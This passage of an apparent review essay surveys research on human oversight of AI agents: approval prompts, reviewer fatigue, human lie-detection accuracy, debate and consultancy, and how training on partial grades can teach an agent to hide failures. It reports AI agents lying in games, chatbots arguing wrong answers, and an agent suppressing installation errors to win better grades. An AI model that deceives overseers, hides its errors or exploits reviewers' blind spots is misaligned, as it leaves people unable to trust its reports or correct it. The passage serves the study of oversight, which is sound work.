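### Unable to oversee, or asked at the wrong points

This evidence could mean that people can't oversee agents, or that designers ask for approval at the wrong points, too often and with too little information. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested the second explanation directly in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In their example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Later the agent asks to send the auditor a file. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, but the agent built the file from the raw invoices. Nobody could tell from the request alone that it breaks the user's instruction.

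In the experiment, 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt. The d′ values below are calculated from the published counts.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests refused | Harmless requests refused | d′ | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 45% | 8% | 1.26 | 16 s |
| Also the exact details of the action | 57% | 10% | 1.45 | 23 s |
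| Also the user's instructions and a log of every step | 68% | 13% | 1.60 | 39 s |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequences | 76% | 14% | 1.77 | 33 s |

Better prompts made people somewhat more likely to refuse any request, but also better at telling unsafe requests from harmless ones. Most of the gain came from adding information. The benefit of reorganising the information is uncertain, with plausible estimates ranging from 20 points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more.

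Even with the barest prompt, these volunteers refused 45% of unsafe requests. That is over three times the share of clearly dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused, although many of the unsafe requests were much harder to recognise. The volunteers judged only 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, and had nothing else to do. The people and the requests also differed, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a good part of the failure in Anthropic's test was due to inattention.

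Informative prompts take time to review, however. Anthropic says developers face dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day. At 33 seconds each, 100 requests would take 55 minutes, and few people would keep that up. Developers therefore seem to need fewer prompts if each is to be more informative, and a person or a system has to choose which requests are worth a developer's time.

Better displays can also raise people's confidence more than their accuracy. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 people judged answers that a web-browsing agent had produced. With a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they spotted wrong answers in 230 seconds, compared with 271 seconds with the ordinary record of the agent's steps. They judged 77% of answers correctly with the new display and 73% with the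 ordinary record, a difference too small to mean much with 12 people. When they accepted a wrong answer, their confidence averaged 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 without it.

Asking people to approve the agent's plan instead has a similar weakness. People read plans and may object to them, but a plan is only what the agent proposes to do. Several of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed nonetheless judged the agent's work by its plan, and one didn't care what it did in between. If the agent departs from the plan partway through, having read it carefully doesn't protect the user, and may even make them less inclined to check.

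For clearly dangerous commands, the evidence favours the second reading, that people are asked badly. It would be stronger if Anthropic had included testers whose only instruction was to look for danger, because nobody knows how many of the 910 who approved the command would have recognised the danger if they had read the command. For hidden faults, the pessimists have the better case. The participants in *Looks Fine to Me* dealt with one small task at a time, without a stream of prompts, and still missed most of the defects. They did not know what could be wrong, and asking them at a different time would not have told them.

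### Does the job wear people down?

Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi go further in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer". They start from Bainbridge's point that skills fade without use and extend it to habits such as looking for evidence and doubting a conclusion, which people practise less once they hand work to agents.

Unlike the automation in Bainbridge's power stations, AI systems are trained on people's reactions, and developers judge agents partly by how often users disapprove. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, their approvals count as success. Training may then favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make the next overseer even less careful. In the worst case, a system learns which failures its users tend to miss.

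They answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. The second is that better tools will solve the problem. They reply that explanations help only people who still have the judgement to use them. The third is that well-aligned systems won't need overseers. They reply that this depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that training on user preferences can't be relied on to produce such systems, since users tend to prefer agreeable and confident answers.

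The argument combines findings from other fields, and its first half is less well supported than its slogan implies. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's sessions looks like fatigue, which a break might cure, rather than a lasting loss of skill. Nobody has yet followed the same overseers of agents for months and measured how many faults they catch. The little evidence available is inconclusive. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* who were used to delegating work to agents did no worse than the others. After all the participants saw how their first three solutions had done, the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Some had simply worked out that the tasks contained traps, but the rise at least suggests that people can get better at finding defects after only three small tasks if they learn what they missed, which users who click "approve" all day seldom do.

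The training loop is so far a prediction, and a reasonable one wherever companies treat approval as proof of good work. Mitchell and colleagues observe that developers increasingly train on feedback from AI models rather than from people, which gives less reason to hope that human feedback will keep correcting the systems. This change should also weaken the loop, since approvals from tired people would count for less, but only because people would have less influence over what the systems learn.

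## How well people detect lies

Even after reading carefully, an overseer has to decide whether to believe an AI agent's plan, its summary of what it did, and its answer when asked whether the tests passed. Psychologists have studied this kind of decision since at least 1941, nearly always with people judging other people. In the usual experiment, people watch videos of strangers and guess whether each one is lying.

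### Lies, deception and honest errors

A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes in order to convince someone. An honest error is a false statement that the speaker believes. Deception is broader than lying and covers any deliberate attempt to create a false belief, even by saying only true things. For example, a builder might try to mislead someone by mentioning that the wiring passed its inspection but not that the cellar has flooded since. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (Markowitz and Levine, 2026) describes a theory that predicts leaving things out is the most common way to deceive.

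An AI's false statement could be any of these. A chatbot that invents a court case because the name resembles real ones in its training data is making something like an honest error. If its operator has told it to hide a product's defect and it denies the defect, it is passing on the operator's lie. A system that nobody told to mislead, but that learned in training to say whatever satisfies its graders, is harder to classify. Applying the definitions above would require settling whether the system believes anything. *RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) cites a working definition that avoids this question by treating deception as the systematic creation of false beliefs for some purpose other than the truth.

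Under that definition, an overseer has to look at the pattern of false statements rather than a single one. If an agent's mistakes about its own work sometimes make the work look better and sometimes worse, they are probably honest. If they nearly always make unfinished work look finished, something in the system favours the false account, whether or not it "knows" the account is false. This matters because an honest system will often correct an error when someone asks it to check again, while a deceptive one has a reason to repeat it.

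### Slightly better than a coin

Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined 206 documents covering 24,483 judges, and researchers still quote their averages. The judges had no special training or equipment and did not know the speakers. In a typical study, 41 people each judged 16 messages, each a little under a minute long. Judges were right 54% of the time, when chance would usually have given 50%. They recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies, because they judged more than half of all messages to be true, a tendency psychologists call the truth bias.

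Accuracy varied little between studies, with a standard deviation of about 4.5 percentage points after Bond and DePaulo allowed for chance variation. No group of judges averaged more than 73%. People whose jobs should have made them good at spotting lies did no better than anyone else.

The judges caught 47% of the lies and mistook 39% of the truths for lies. Their d′, the signal detection measure of how well they told the two apart, averaged about 0.24, compared with 1.26 for the volunteers who judged AI agents' requests from a short description. In studies where people caught more of the lies, they also tended to doubt more of the truths (r = −.53). Bond and DePaulo therefore attribute most of the variation between studies to how suspicious the judges were, and little of it to how well they could tell lies from truths.

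*How Analytic Approaches Shape Deception Detection Results*, a reanalysis of 14 experiments with 32,776 judgements, calls human lie detection poor in absolute terms but, statistically, much better than chance. Both descriptions are fair, because a four-point edge over chance that appears across hundreds of studies is real but almost useless for deciding whether to believe one statement.

### When lies are rare

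Of the 384 groups of judges in the meta-analysis, 343 judged equal numbers of lies and truths. People rarely encounter that mix in ordinary life. The University of Alabama at Birmingham describes a study in which more than 630 people kept a diary of their lies for three months. About three-quarters of them told no more than two lies a day, while the top 1% told more than 15.

Let q be the share of statements that are lies. A judge who is right about 47% of lies and 61% of truths has an overall accuracy of

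accuracy = 0.47q + 0.61(1 − q)

The same judge wrongly accuses 39% of truthful speakers, so the share of accusations that are right is

0.47q ÷ (0.47q + 0.39(1 − q))

| Share of lies | Judge's accuracy | Accuracy of believing everyone | Accusations that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 48% | 10% | 92% |
| 50% | 54% | 50% | 55% |
| 10% | 60% | 90% | 12% |
| 1% | 61% | 99% | 1.2% |

When one statement in a hundred is a lie, the judge looks more accurate than in the laboratory, but an accusation raises the chance that a statement is a lie only from 1% to 1.2%. Out of 1,000 statements, the judge labels about 391 as lies and is right about 5 of them.

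Serota, Park and colleagues (2014), in *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*, tested the first formula by varying the share of lies in three experiments with 120, 205 and 243 people. Accuracy rose linearly with the share of honest messages, as the formula predicts.

The formula assumes that the 47% and the 61% stay fixed. The prevalence effect may apply here too, with judges calling fewer statements lies once they have learned that lies are rare. Most people outside a laboratory also haven't been asked to look for lies. In *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* (2021), the communication researcher Timothy Levine argues that people detect almost no lies as they hear them unless something brings lying to mind. If so, 47% is too high for an overseer who is thinking about whether the code works, not whether the agent is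 honest.

Software can make the opposite mistake and judge too many people to be liars. Neuroscience News' *AI Can Spot Lies, But Not as Well as Humans Can* covers 12 studies in which a Google model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, judged whether people were lying. In a set of interrogations about cheating, it judged more than three-quarters of the people to be lying. On interviews that people judge correctly over 70% of the time, its accuracy fell to 15.9% when the share of lies was realistic, because most speakers were then honest and it judged most of them to be lying.

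### Faint signs or a few bad liars

The obvious explanation for the 54% accuracy rate is that people look for the wrong signs. In a survey of 58 countries, the most common belief in 51 of them was that liars avoid eye contact. A review of 158 possible signs of lying found that avoiding eye contact is not a reliable one.

In *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, Hartwig and Bond (2011) tested this explanation and mostly rejected it, because the signs people mention aren't the ones that sway them. Eye contact was only weakly correlated with judges' verdicts (r = −.15). Judges were much more likely to call someone a liar if the person seemed incompetent (r = .59) or ambivalent (r = .49). Across 57 signs, those that swayed judges were largely those that do accompany lying, but they were much more weakly linked to actual lying than to judges' verdicts. For example, lies contain somewhat less detail than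 truths (r = −.20), but judges treated a lack of detail as a considerably stronger sign than it is (r = −.37).

Hartwig and Bond then measured accuracy as the correlation between verdicts and the truth, and split it into three factors:

0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93

The 0.36 measures how well speakers' behaviour predicts whether they are lying. The 0.63 measures how well the same behaviour predicts the judges' verdicts, and the 0.93 measures how closely the two sets of predictions agree. Teaching judges which signs to use could raise only the 0.93, and even a perfect 1 would lift accuracy only from 0.21 to 0.23. In other judgement tasks that researchers have analysed this way, the equivalent of the 0.36 averages 0.80. If speakers' behaviour predicted lying that well, the same judges' accuracy would be 0.47.

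The 0.93 is less certain than it looks, because Hartwig and Bond calculated it from the other three numbers by assuming that whatever the models left unexplained on each side was unrelated. With a more realistic assumption from other fields, they got between 0.73 and 0.86. Levine adds in *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection* (2022) that signs come in clusters, so a model that treats them as separate may give spurious results. A more recent experiment, *I Told You So!* (2026), still found that knowing the right signs is not much help. People with more accurate beliefs about verbal signs found truthful statements slightly more credible, but were no better at identifying lies.

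Levine (2014), in *Truth-Default Theory (TDT)*, proposed that people believe what others tell them unless something triggers suspicion, such as an apparent motive to lie, an inconsistency or a warning from a third party. Usually the possibility of a lie doesn't occur to them. Levine once saw this truth bias as lazy thinking but now considers it sensible, because most people are honest most of the time and communication would break down without it.

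On this view, the 54% comes from a few transparent liars whom almost anyone can catch, while judges are guessing about everybody else. The averages fit this easily. Suppose judges call 39% of statements lies whoever makes them, except that they always catch a transparent liar. If t is the share of liars who are transparent, then

t + 0.39(1 − t) = 0.47

which makes t about 0.13. One bad liar in eight would be enough to produce the whole effect. It also fits that judges barely differ from one another in skill, since the outcome would depend on who is lying. But faint signs in every liar and glaring signs in a few can give the same average, so the 54% can't decide between the two explanations. If Levine is right, an overseer who has caught several crude lies has learned very little about the lies that got past.

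*A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) revisits Bond and DePaulo's data using truth-default theory. It focuses on the truth bias, the veracity effect (people's higher accuracy on truths than on lies), and the implications of the 50–50 split between truths and lies that nearly every experiment used. The split matters because, by the formula above, the same judges with the same habits would score anywhere from 47% to 61% depending only on how many of the speakers lied.

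Street rejects the idea that people believe others by default. In Street's "adaptive lie detector" account, people make an informed guess, and when they have no good clues they rely on what they know about how common lies are. Levine and Street (2024) compare this account with Levine's truth-default theory in *Lie–truth judgments*. Both theories imply that the overseer of a usually honest system will usually believe it, though in Street's account the overseer has at least considered whether it is lying.

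### What does raise accuracy

Making people more suspicious is not enough to make them good at detecting lies. In Levine's first experiment on deception, even participants made highly suspicious believed more than they doubted. Stel and van Dijk (2021), in *Response*, report that people they had made distrustful judged both lies and truths less accurately. Levine disputes this and argues that distrust improves accuracy when the speaker is lying and reduces it when the speaker is honest. Neither position suggests that a general warning to be sceptical would make an overseer better at telling lies from truths.

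Asking questions isn't enough to detect lies. Levine describes a "probing effect", in which questioning a speaker makes people find the speaker more believable, even when the answers are the same. An overseer who asks an agent "are you sure?" and gets a confident yes may therefore trust the agent more without having learned anything new.

People detect lies more accurately when they have something to compare the statement with. Levine (2022) distinguishes content, which is what the speaker's words mean, from cues, which are specific, countable behaviours, and demeanour, which is the overall impression a speaker gives. Levine recommends ignoring cues and demeanour, because some honest people seem shifty and some liars seem sincere. An interviewer should investigate before the interview, ask open questions, check whatever details they can, and revise the verdict as they learn more.

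Investigators who gather evidence first can also use it strategically. Suppose an investigator knows from a toll record that a suspect's car crossed a bridge on Tuesday night. Showing the record straight away lets a liar make up an innocent reason for the trip. If the investigator first asks about Tuesday evening, an honest driver will probably mention the bridge, while a liar may well claim to have stayed at home. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) reports that people who use methods like this, or a structured analysis of what a speaker said, can reach about 70% accuracy. Having seen the speaker before helps much less, raising accuracy from 52% to 56% in Bond and DePaulo's data.

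A judge who is right about 70% of both lies and truths would still not be much use against rare lies. If one statement in a hundred is a lie, only 2.3% of the judge's accusations are right. Hard evidence does better because it seldom contradicts a true statement. Suppose, with invented figures, that a check of the records catches half of the lies and wrongly flags one true statement in a thousand. At the same rate of lying, about 83% of the flagged statements are lies.

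### Lies without a face

An AI that communicates in text has no face or voice to read, but this should make its lies only slightly harder for an overseer to detect. In Bond and DePaulo's data, people who read transcripts judged about as accurately as people who heard the speakers or watched them with sound. People who watched silent video did worst, at 50.5% accuracy.

Records are easier to get for AI agents than for human suspects. The software that runs an agent can log every command, so an overseer can check a claim such as "I ran the tests and they passed" against the log, as the investigator did with the toll record. This works only if the agent can't edit the log, and only for claims about the agent's own actions, not for questions such as whether its medical advice is right.

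A model normally doesn't remember earlier sessions the way a human suspect remembers earlier interviews, so an overseer can also ask it the same question in 20 separate sessions, with different wording each time. If the answers contradict each other, at least one is false, though the cause may be randomness rather than deceit. Consistent answers are weaker evidence, since a model can repeat the same false answer every time.

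Candussio and colleagues tested how well people detect lies by AI, using an online game in which a player questions two AI agents about an incident, such as an offensive message sent from a festival's email account. One agent is guilty and is allowed to lie, and the other must tell the truth. The player can ask each agent up to four questions and then shuts one off. During a three-day trial in Italian, players shut off the guilty agent in 56.6% of 415 completed games. The margin of error is about five points, so this is better than guessing and close to how well people detect human liars.

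Yet the lying agent's answers tended to be shorter, more hedged and less helpful, and a simple rule based on such features identified it 75.6% of the time. The players missed fairly clear signs, which is nearly the reverse of what Hartwig and Bond found with human liars, where people look for roughly the right signs but the signs are faint. The players may not have tried very hard, as they asked fewer than five of the eight questions allowed per game on average. The signs may also be specific to one model playing a role, and an overseer who learned to distrust short answers could do worse against a system that lies in long ones.

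In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied people who had not been asked to look for lies. Participants answered 30 tricky questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot for up to five minutes each. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to always argue for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others.

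When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the honest assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and the dishonest one 21%. When they didn't, the figures were 38% and 48%, and Jones and colleagues count the two assistants as equally persuasive. People who talked repeatedly with an assistant that was wrong every time did not become warier of it unless they learned it had been wrong. Levine would expect this where nothing triggers suspicion. Trust in the assistants started high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion, and people who enjoy thinking hard resisted best.

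Feedback worked quickly, which is encouraging for overseers. Five conversations were enough to produce a gap of 46 points. But Jones and colleagues could supply the right answers because they had chosen questions with known answers, and people often consult an AI because they don't have the answer.

*Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) concludes that AI deceives better than people do in the party game Mafia, where two secret "mafia" players try to avoid detection while the other players vote on whom to throw out. The study compared 35 games between copies of GPT-4o with 28 games between people. Another model, GPT-4 Turbo, judged the transcripts instead of a person. It correctly named at least one mafia player in 52% of the AI transcripts and 59% of the human ones.

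With so few games, chance alone could produce a gap larger than the roughly six points found here. The AI transcripts were also much longer, averaging nearly 30,000 words per game against about 430 for the human ones, so the detector had to find the AI liars in roughly 70 times as much text. In the games that lasted longest it did better on the AI transcripts, though there were only nine of those. The experiment shows that one language model had some trouble spotting another's lies, but it did not test how well people would do.

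### Help from a lie detector

Specialised programs that analyse text to detect lies are right between 60% and 90% of the time, according to Loconte and colleagues, but they tend to lose accuracy on kinds of statement they weren't trained on. General chatbots are no better than people. Markowitz and Levine had four language models judge 700 statements made by people, with and without documents explaining one of seven theories of deception. Accuracy was 54.5% with the theories and 54.6% without. The share of statements the models judged true ranged from 32% with one theory to 88% with truth-default theory. In signal detection terms, the theories changed the models' threshold but barely changed their sensitivity.

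Loconte and colleagues tested how people would use a much better detector than these. They asked 373 people to judge ten written accounts each of events such as surgery or a car accident. Half the accounts were false. Participants saw a verdict beside each account, supposedly from an AI, on a scale from "lie" to "truth". The researchers had simulated the verdicts, which were right 89% of the time for some participants and 54% for others.

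They scored the results by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen lie looks more suspicious to the judge than a randomly chosen truth. An AUC of 0.5 means the judge does no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect score.

| Detector's accuracy | Detector alone | People with the detector |
|---|---|---|
| 89% | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| 54% | 0.54 | 0.57 |

With the good detector, people did much worse than they would have by copying its verdicts. With the poor one, they did not significantly outperform it. The study had no group without a detector, but other studies suggest that unaided people would have scored only a little above 0.5, so the good detector probably helped them a great deal. That would fit the meta-analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues. Loconte and colleagues describe an earlier study in which a program was right 69% of the time, but accuracy fell to chance when people could adjust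 or overrule it.

People mostly resisted accusations. On a 100-point scale, participants with the good detector moved its "lie" verdicts an average of 17 points towards truth, but moved its "truth" verdicts only 3 points towards lie. They departed furthest from the most confident accusations, partly because anyone who keeps their slider near the middle will end up far from an extreme verdict. Discounting the detector's confidence did no harm in itself, because the simulated confidence was random and unrelated to accuracy. These points don't easily explain why participants resisted "lie" verdicts more than "truth" verdicts. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people overrate their own ability to spot lies, believe others by default, and dislike the social consequences of calling someone a liar. The last reason may matter less when the suspect is an AI, though none of these studies tested that.

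Whether the resistance is a mistake depends on how common lies are. Half of the accounts in the experiment were false, so the good detector's accusations were right about 89% of the time, and participants should generally have accepted them. If only one statement in a hundred were a lie, about 92% of the same detector's accusations would be false, and an overseer who doubted them all would usually be right. But that overseer would also dismiss the few true accusations, unless there was a record to check them against.

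## Judging a system that knows more than the judge

Checking whether an AI has read a contract correctly takes legal knowledge, since a log can't show whether the reading is right. People often use the AI because they lack that knowledge, so they have to grade answers they couldn't have produced themselves.

Alignment researchers call this problem scalable oversight and look for ways a weaker judge can reliably grade a stronger system. Most of their experiments use questions whose answers the researchers know and the judges don't.

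### Deferring, consultancy and debate

A judge who can't assess an AI's answers could accept every one, and would then be right as often as the AI is. Any method that takes the judge's time ought to beat this baseline on overall accuracy, or at least catch a useful share of the AI's errors.

In consultancy, one AI argues for a single answer, and the judge can usually question it. Researchers normally assign the answer at random, so the AI argues for the wrong answer half the time and a judge who always agrees scores 50%. In *open consultancy*, the AI argues for the answer it would have given anyway, as an ordinary chatbot does, so a judge who always agrees scores as well as the AI.

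In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate, in which two AIs argue for opposing answers. The method relies on each side to point out the other's errors, and it assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

Debate has beaten ordinary consultancy in several experiments, but ordinary consultancy is easy to beat when the consultant is wrong half the time. It also gets worse as the consultant improves. In a 2024 experiment that Recchia and colleagues describe, judges agreed more often with stronger AI consultants, so their accuracy fell. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which any method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a modern frontier model.

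### Questioning the AI

Recchia and colleagues compared people's performance with what they would have achieved by always deferring to the chatbot. In their first study, 192 online participants each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave their own answer, questioned a chatbot for as long as they liked, and answered again. The researchers had told them that the chatbot was right most of the time but not always. Its direct answer was right on exactly three of each person's four questions.

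Participants answered 55% of the questions correctly on their own and 71% after talking to the chatbot, slightly less than they would have scored by copying its answers. They spent about seven minutes on each question.

Participants became more confident in the chatbot's answer whether or not it was right. The odds they gave it rose by a factor of about 4.5 when it was right and about 2.2 when it was wrong. Some rise was reasonable even for wrong answers. Someone who has no idea which of two answers is right, and learns only that the chatbot is right three times in four, should go from even odds to 3 to 1 on whichever answer it gives. The larger rise for right answers shows that participants could tell good answers from bad ones to some extent.

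Participants got the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the chatbot's direct answer was wrong, or 38%. Their overall accuracy implies they were right in about 82% of the other cases, which gives a d′ of about 0.6. This is better than people manage with human liars (0.24), but it overstates what their questioning achieved. In 20 of the 72 cases, the chatbot argued for the right answer during the conversation. In another 12, the participant had clicked the wrong button, already knew the answer, broke the rules by looking it up, or learned nothing useful. That leaves 40 cases, or 21% of the chatbot's errors, in which people drew out a contradiction or pieced together the right answer from its replies. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions won't work against a system that deceives competently, or one that is consistently mistaken.

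Half of the participants first read two AI-written arguments, one for each answer. They were right more often than the other group when the chatbot was wrong, but their overall accuracy was not significantly higher (73% against 69%). The odds they gave the chatbot's answer rose by a factor of about 2.9, compared with 5 in the other group, and they showed no sign of being more selective about when to believe it. They seem mostly to have set a stricter threshold for believing the chatbot, although their accuracy on the questions it got right was not measurably lower.

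In an earlier study, from 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who talked with a language model answered hard questions better than people alone or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed those conversations and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, people who had exchanged more than one round of messages with the model were less likely to be right. They suspect that many people answered on their own when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's answer.

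That strategy can score higher than either partner alone without anyone judging an argument. Suppose, with invented figures, that each question has four options, people know 40% of the answers, and the model gets 60% right. People who guess the rest score 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 55%. If they ask the model instead of guessing, they score 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 76%. The gain over the model alone disappears once the model knows everything the people know.

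The reanalysis doesn't prove that people worked this way. They may have talked longer about harder questions, which would produce the same pattern. The strategy doesn't explain why people also did better than the model on the study's reading questions.

Both of Recchia's studies used OpenAI models from 2023. Current models get far more questions right, so people who deferred to them would score higher now. The contradictions that gave the old chatbot away are probably also rarer.

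### Research that confirms a wrong answer

A judge who only questions the AI gets all the evidence from the system being judged. In the second study by Recchia and colleagues, 106 freelancers could look for evidence elsewhere. Over several weeks, each answered 48 questions from similar fields. For each question they gave a first estimate, read GPT-4's answer and its argument, and spent about 20 minutes researching online without AI tools. Half also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4.

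GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time. Participants scored 74% without the list and 73% with it. The list may have failed because it was poor. Experts thought only about 40% of its points were likely to help a non-expert. Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answer and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 main participants, and two scored 50% and 58%, lower than almost all of them. Ten people is a small sample, but these results suggest that skill at research varies a great deal and that reading the AI's answer first may not help the best researchers.

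People were more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing their research, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. An AI's argument contains many claims, and someone who confirms a few may conclude that the answer is right when the error is in a claim they never checked. Offering the last 39 participants a bonus of $15 per right answer did not remove the effect.

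This is better evidence of bias than the rise in confidence in the first study, which was partly reasonable. Fair research into a wrong answer should on average make a person less sure of it. The main exception, which the study can't rule out, is when the web pages people find contain the same mistake as the AI, which learned largely from the web.

The bias can also affect overseers who haven't seen the AI's answer but can guess it. Recchia and colleagues give the example of a tester deciding whether a powerful model is telling the truth when it claims to be aligned. The tester knows in advance what the model will claim, has seen it be right about many other things, and may work for a company that hopes the claim is true.

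### What a debate adds

In a debate, a judge who holds a mistaken belief hears someone argue against it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 507 human judgments. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement about a technical subject that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half the participants started with a false general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft have never existed. Participants then either read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, in which each copy had three turns of up to 100 words, or questioned a single copy that argued for one of the statements.

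| Method | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a different question on the same subject | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gains from debate and from both kinds of voting were statistically significant, but the gain on the different question was not significant. Consultancy made judges more confident without making them more accurate.

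The rise from 41.3% to 57.6% overstates how much debate helped the judges. They began below the 50% expected from guessing, so a debate that only made them give up their beliefs and guess would have produced about half of the gain. The percentages also imply that the debate group had only about 92 people, so the margin of error on 57.6% is about ten points, and it is not clear that the judges ended up better than chance.

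Deferring to the AI would have worked much better. When Carro and colleagues gave five commercial AI models the same choices without a debate, the models picked the true statement 85% to 93% of the time, probably because the facts were in their training data. The best human result in the table is 20 points below that. The comparison is a little unfair to debate, which is meant to help when nobody can be sure the AI will answer honestly. Still, in a field where AI is usually honest and well informed, an overseer who judges debates would make many more mistakes than one who just asks the AI.

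Carro and colleagues report that, in earlier experiments, debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Without this information gap, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. Debate may therefore help mainly by giving the judge new facts, which would explain why it helped people here but not most AI judges, which already knew the facts.

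Judges were right more often when they were more confident. Across the debate and group-discussion conditions, 61% of judgments after the debate were right. Among the 28% of judgments made with a confidence of 85 or more out of 100, 75% were right. An organisation could act on the confident judgments and send the rest to an expert, although this would not work for every kind of oversight. In *Looks Fine to Me*, programmers who missed a hidden defect were usually confident that they hadn't.

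### Votes and panels

Voting helps when each judge is right more often than not and judges don't all make the same mistakes. If three independent judges are each right 57.6% of the time, their majority is right about 61% of the time (0.576³ + 3 × 0.576² × 0.424). Weighting votes by confidence helps further if the more confident judges are more often right, as they were here. Carro and colleagues calculated the votes afterwards from individual judgments, so no group met to vote.

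Some participants discussed the question in small groups after the debate, but this did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

Discussion among AI judges can do harm. Carro and colleagues instructed some copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to hold the true general belief and others the false one, showed them a debate, and let them discuss it in panels of three or seven. In the panels of three, judges in the minority who held the true belief gave up the right answer 25.8% of the time, and those who held the false belief switched to the right answer 17.7% of the time. In the panels of seven, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%. As a group, the judges who gave up the right answer had been more confident than the minority judges who were wrong.

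The pattern reversed when the judges were different AI models with different personas. In diverse panels of seven, minority judges gave up the right answer 11.1% of the time and corrected a wrong one 27.8% of the time. In panels of three, the reversal was weaker and could be due to chance. The diverse panels differed from the others in both models and personas, so it isn't clear which helped. These results are about AI judges and may not apply to people, but they give companies reason to be cautious about replacing one human overseer with several copies of the same model.

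### How approval can teach a system to hide failures

A judge's mistakes also affect a system's later behaviour when its developers train it on people's grades, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed what happens when the graders see only part of the work in *When Your AIs Deceive You*.

In one example, an AI agent is supposed to install software, and the grader sees only a log. The agent can install the software normally, so that any error appears in the log. It can also add an instruction that suppresses error messages, or skip the installation. If the log is empty, the grader can't tell whether the agent skipped the installation or tried, failed and hid the error.

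Suppose, with invented figures, that the installation succeeds half the time. A success is worth 6 points to the user, a visible failure −5, a hidden failure −8 and a skipped installation 0. The grader scores an empty log by how likely they think a hidden failure is. A trusting grader puts this at 10% and scores the log 0.1 × −8 = −0.8. A suspicious grader puts it at 70% and scores the log 0.7 × −8 = −5.6.

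| What the agent does | True average value | Average grade, trusting grader | Average grade, suspicious grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install, errors shown | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Install, errors hidden | −1.0 | 2.6 | 0.2 |
| Skip the installation | 0 | −0.8 | −5.6 |

Showing errors is best for the user, but training on the trusting grader's scores would teach the agent to hide them. With these figures, showing errors earns a higher score only if the grader thinks an empty log is more than 62.5% likely to conceal a failure (5 ÷ 8). The agent can learn to hide errors without intending to deceive.

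Lang and colleagues prove a general version. For any way of behaving,

average grade − average true value = average overestimate − average underestimate

where the terms on the right are how far the grader overrates and underrates the work. Suppose that training finds the behaviour with the highest grade, and that this is not the behaviour that is best for the user. Compared with the best behaviour, it has a higher grade and a lower true value, so the left side of the equation is larger. The right side must be larger too, which means that the grader overrates the work more, underrates it less, or both. Overrating it more is what happens with the hidden errors. Underrating it less sounds harmless, but it can mean that the agent wastes effort on proving itself, for example by filling the log with detail that the user doesn't want. The proof assumes unlimited feedback and a grader whose view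 depends only on what the agent did.

If developers knew exactly what graders believe when they see an empty log, they could correct for those beliefs in training. Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated graders in four small cases. It produced the best behaviour in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, the feedback didn't contain enough information, because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed errors. Developers therefore couldn't learn from any number of grades how much the grader minds the suppression.

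*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) extends the problem to any grader whose mistakes follow a pattern. If the pattern is learnable, a capable enough system is guaranteed to generalise in an undesirable way, for example by predicting what the grader will say instead of reporting what it knows. Even a grader who makes no mistakes during training may not prevent this, because an honest system and one that predicts the grader receive identical grades. Training may produce either, and the difference appears only later, on a case that the grader would get wrong.

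### What training experiments found

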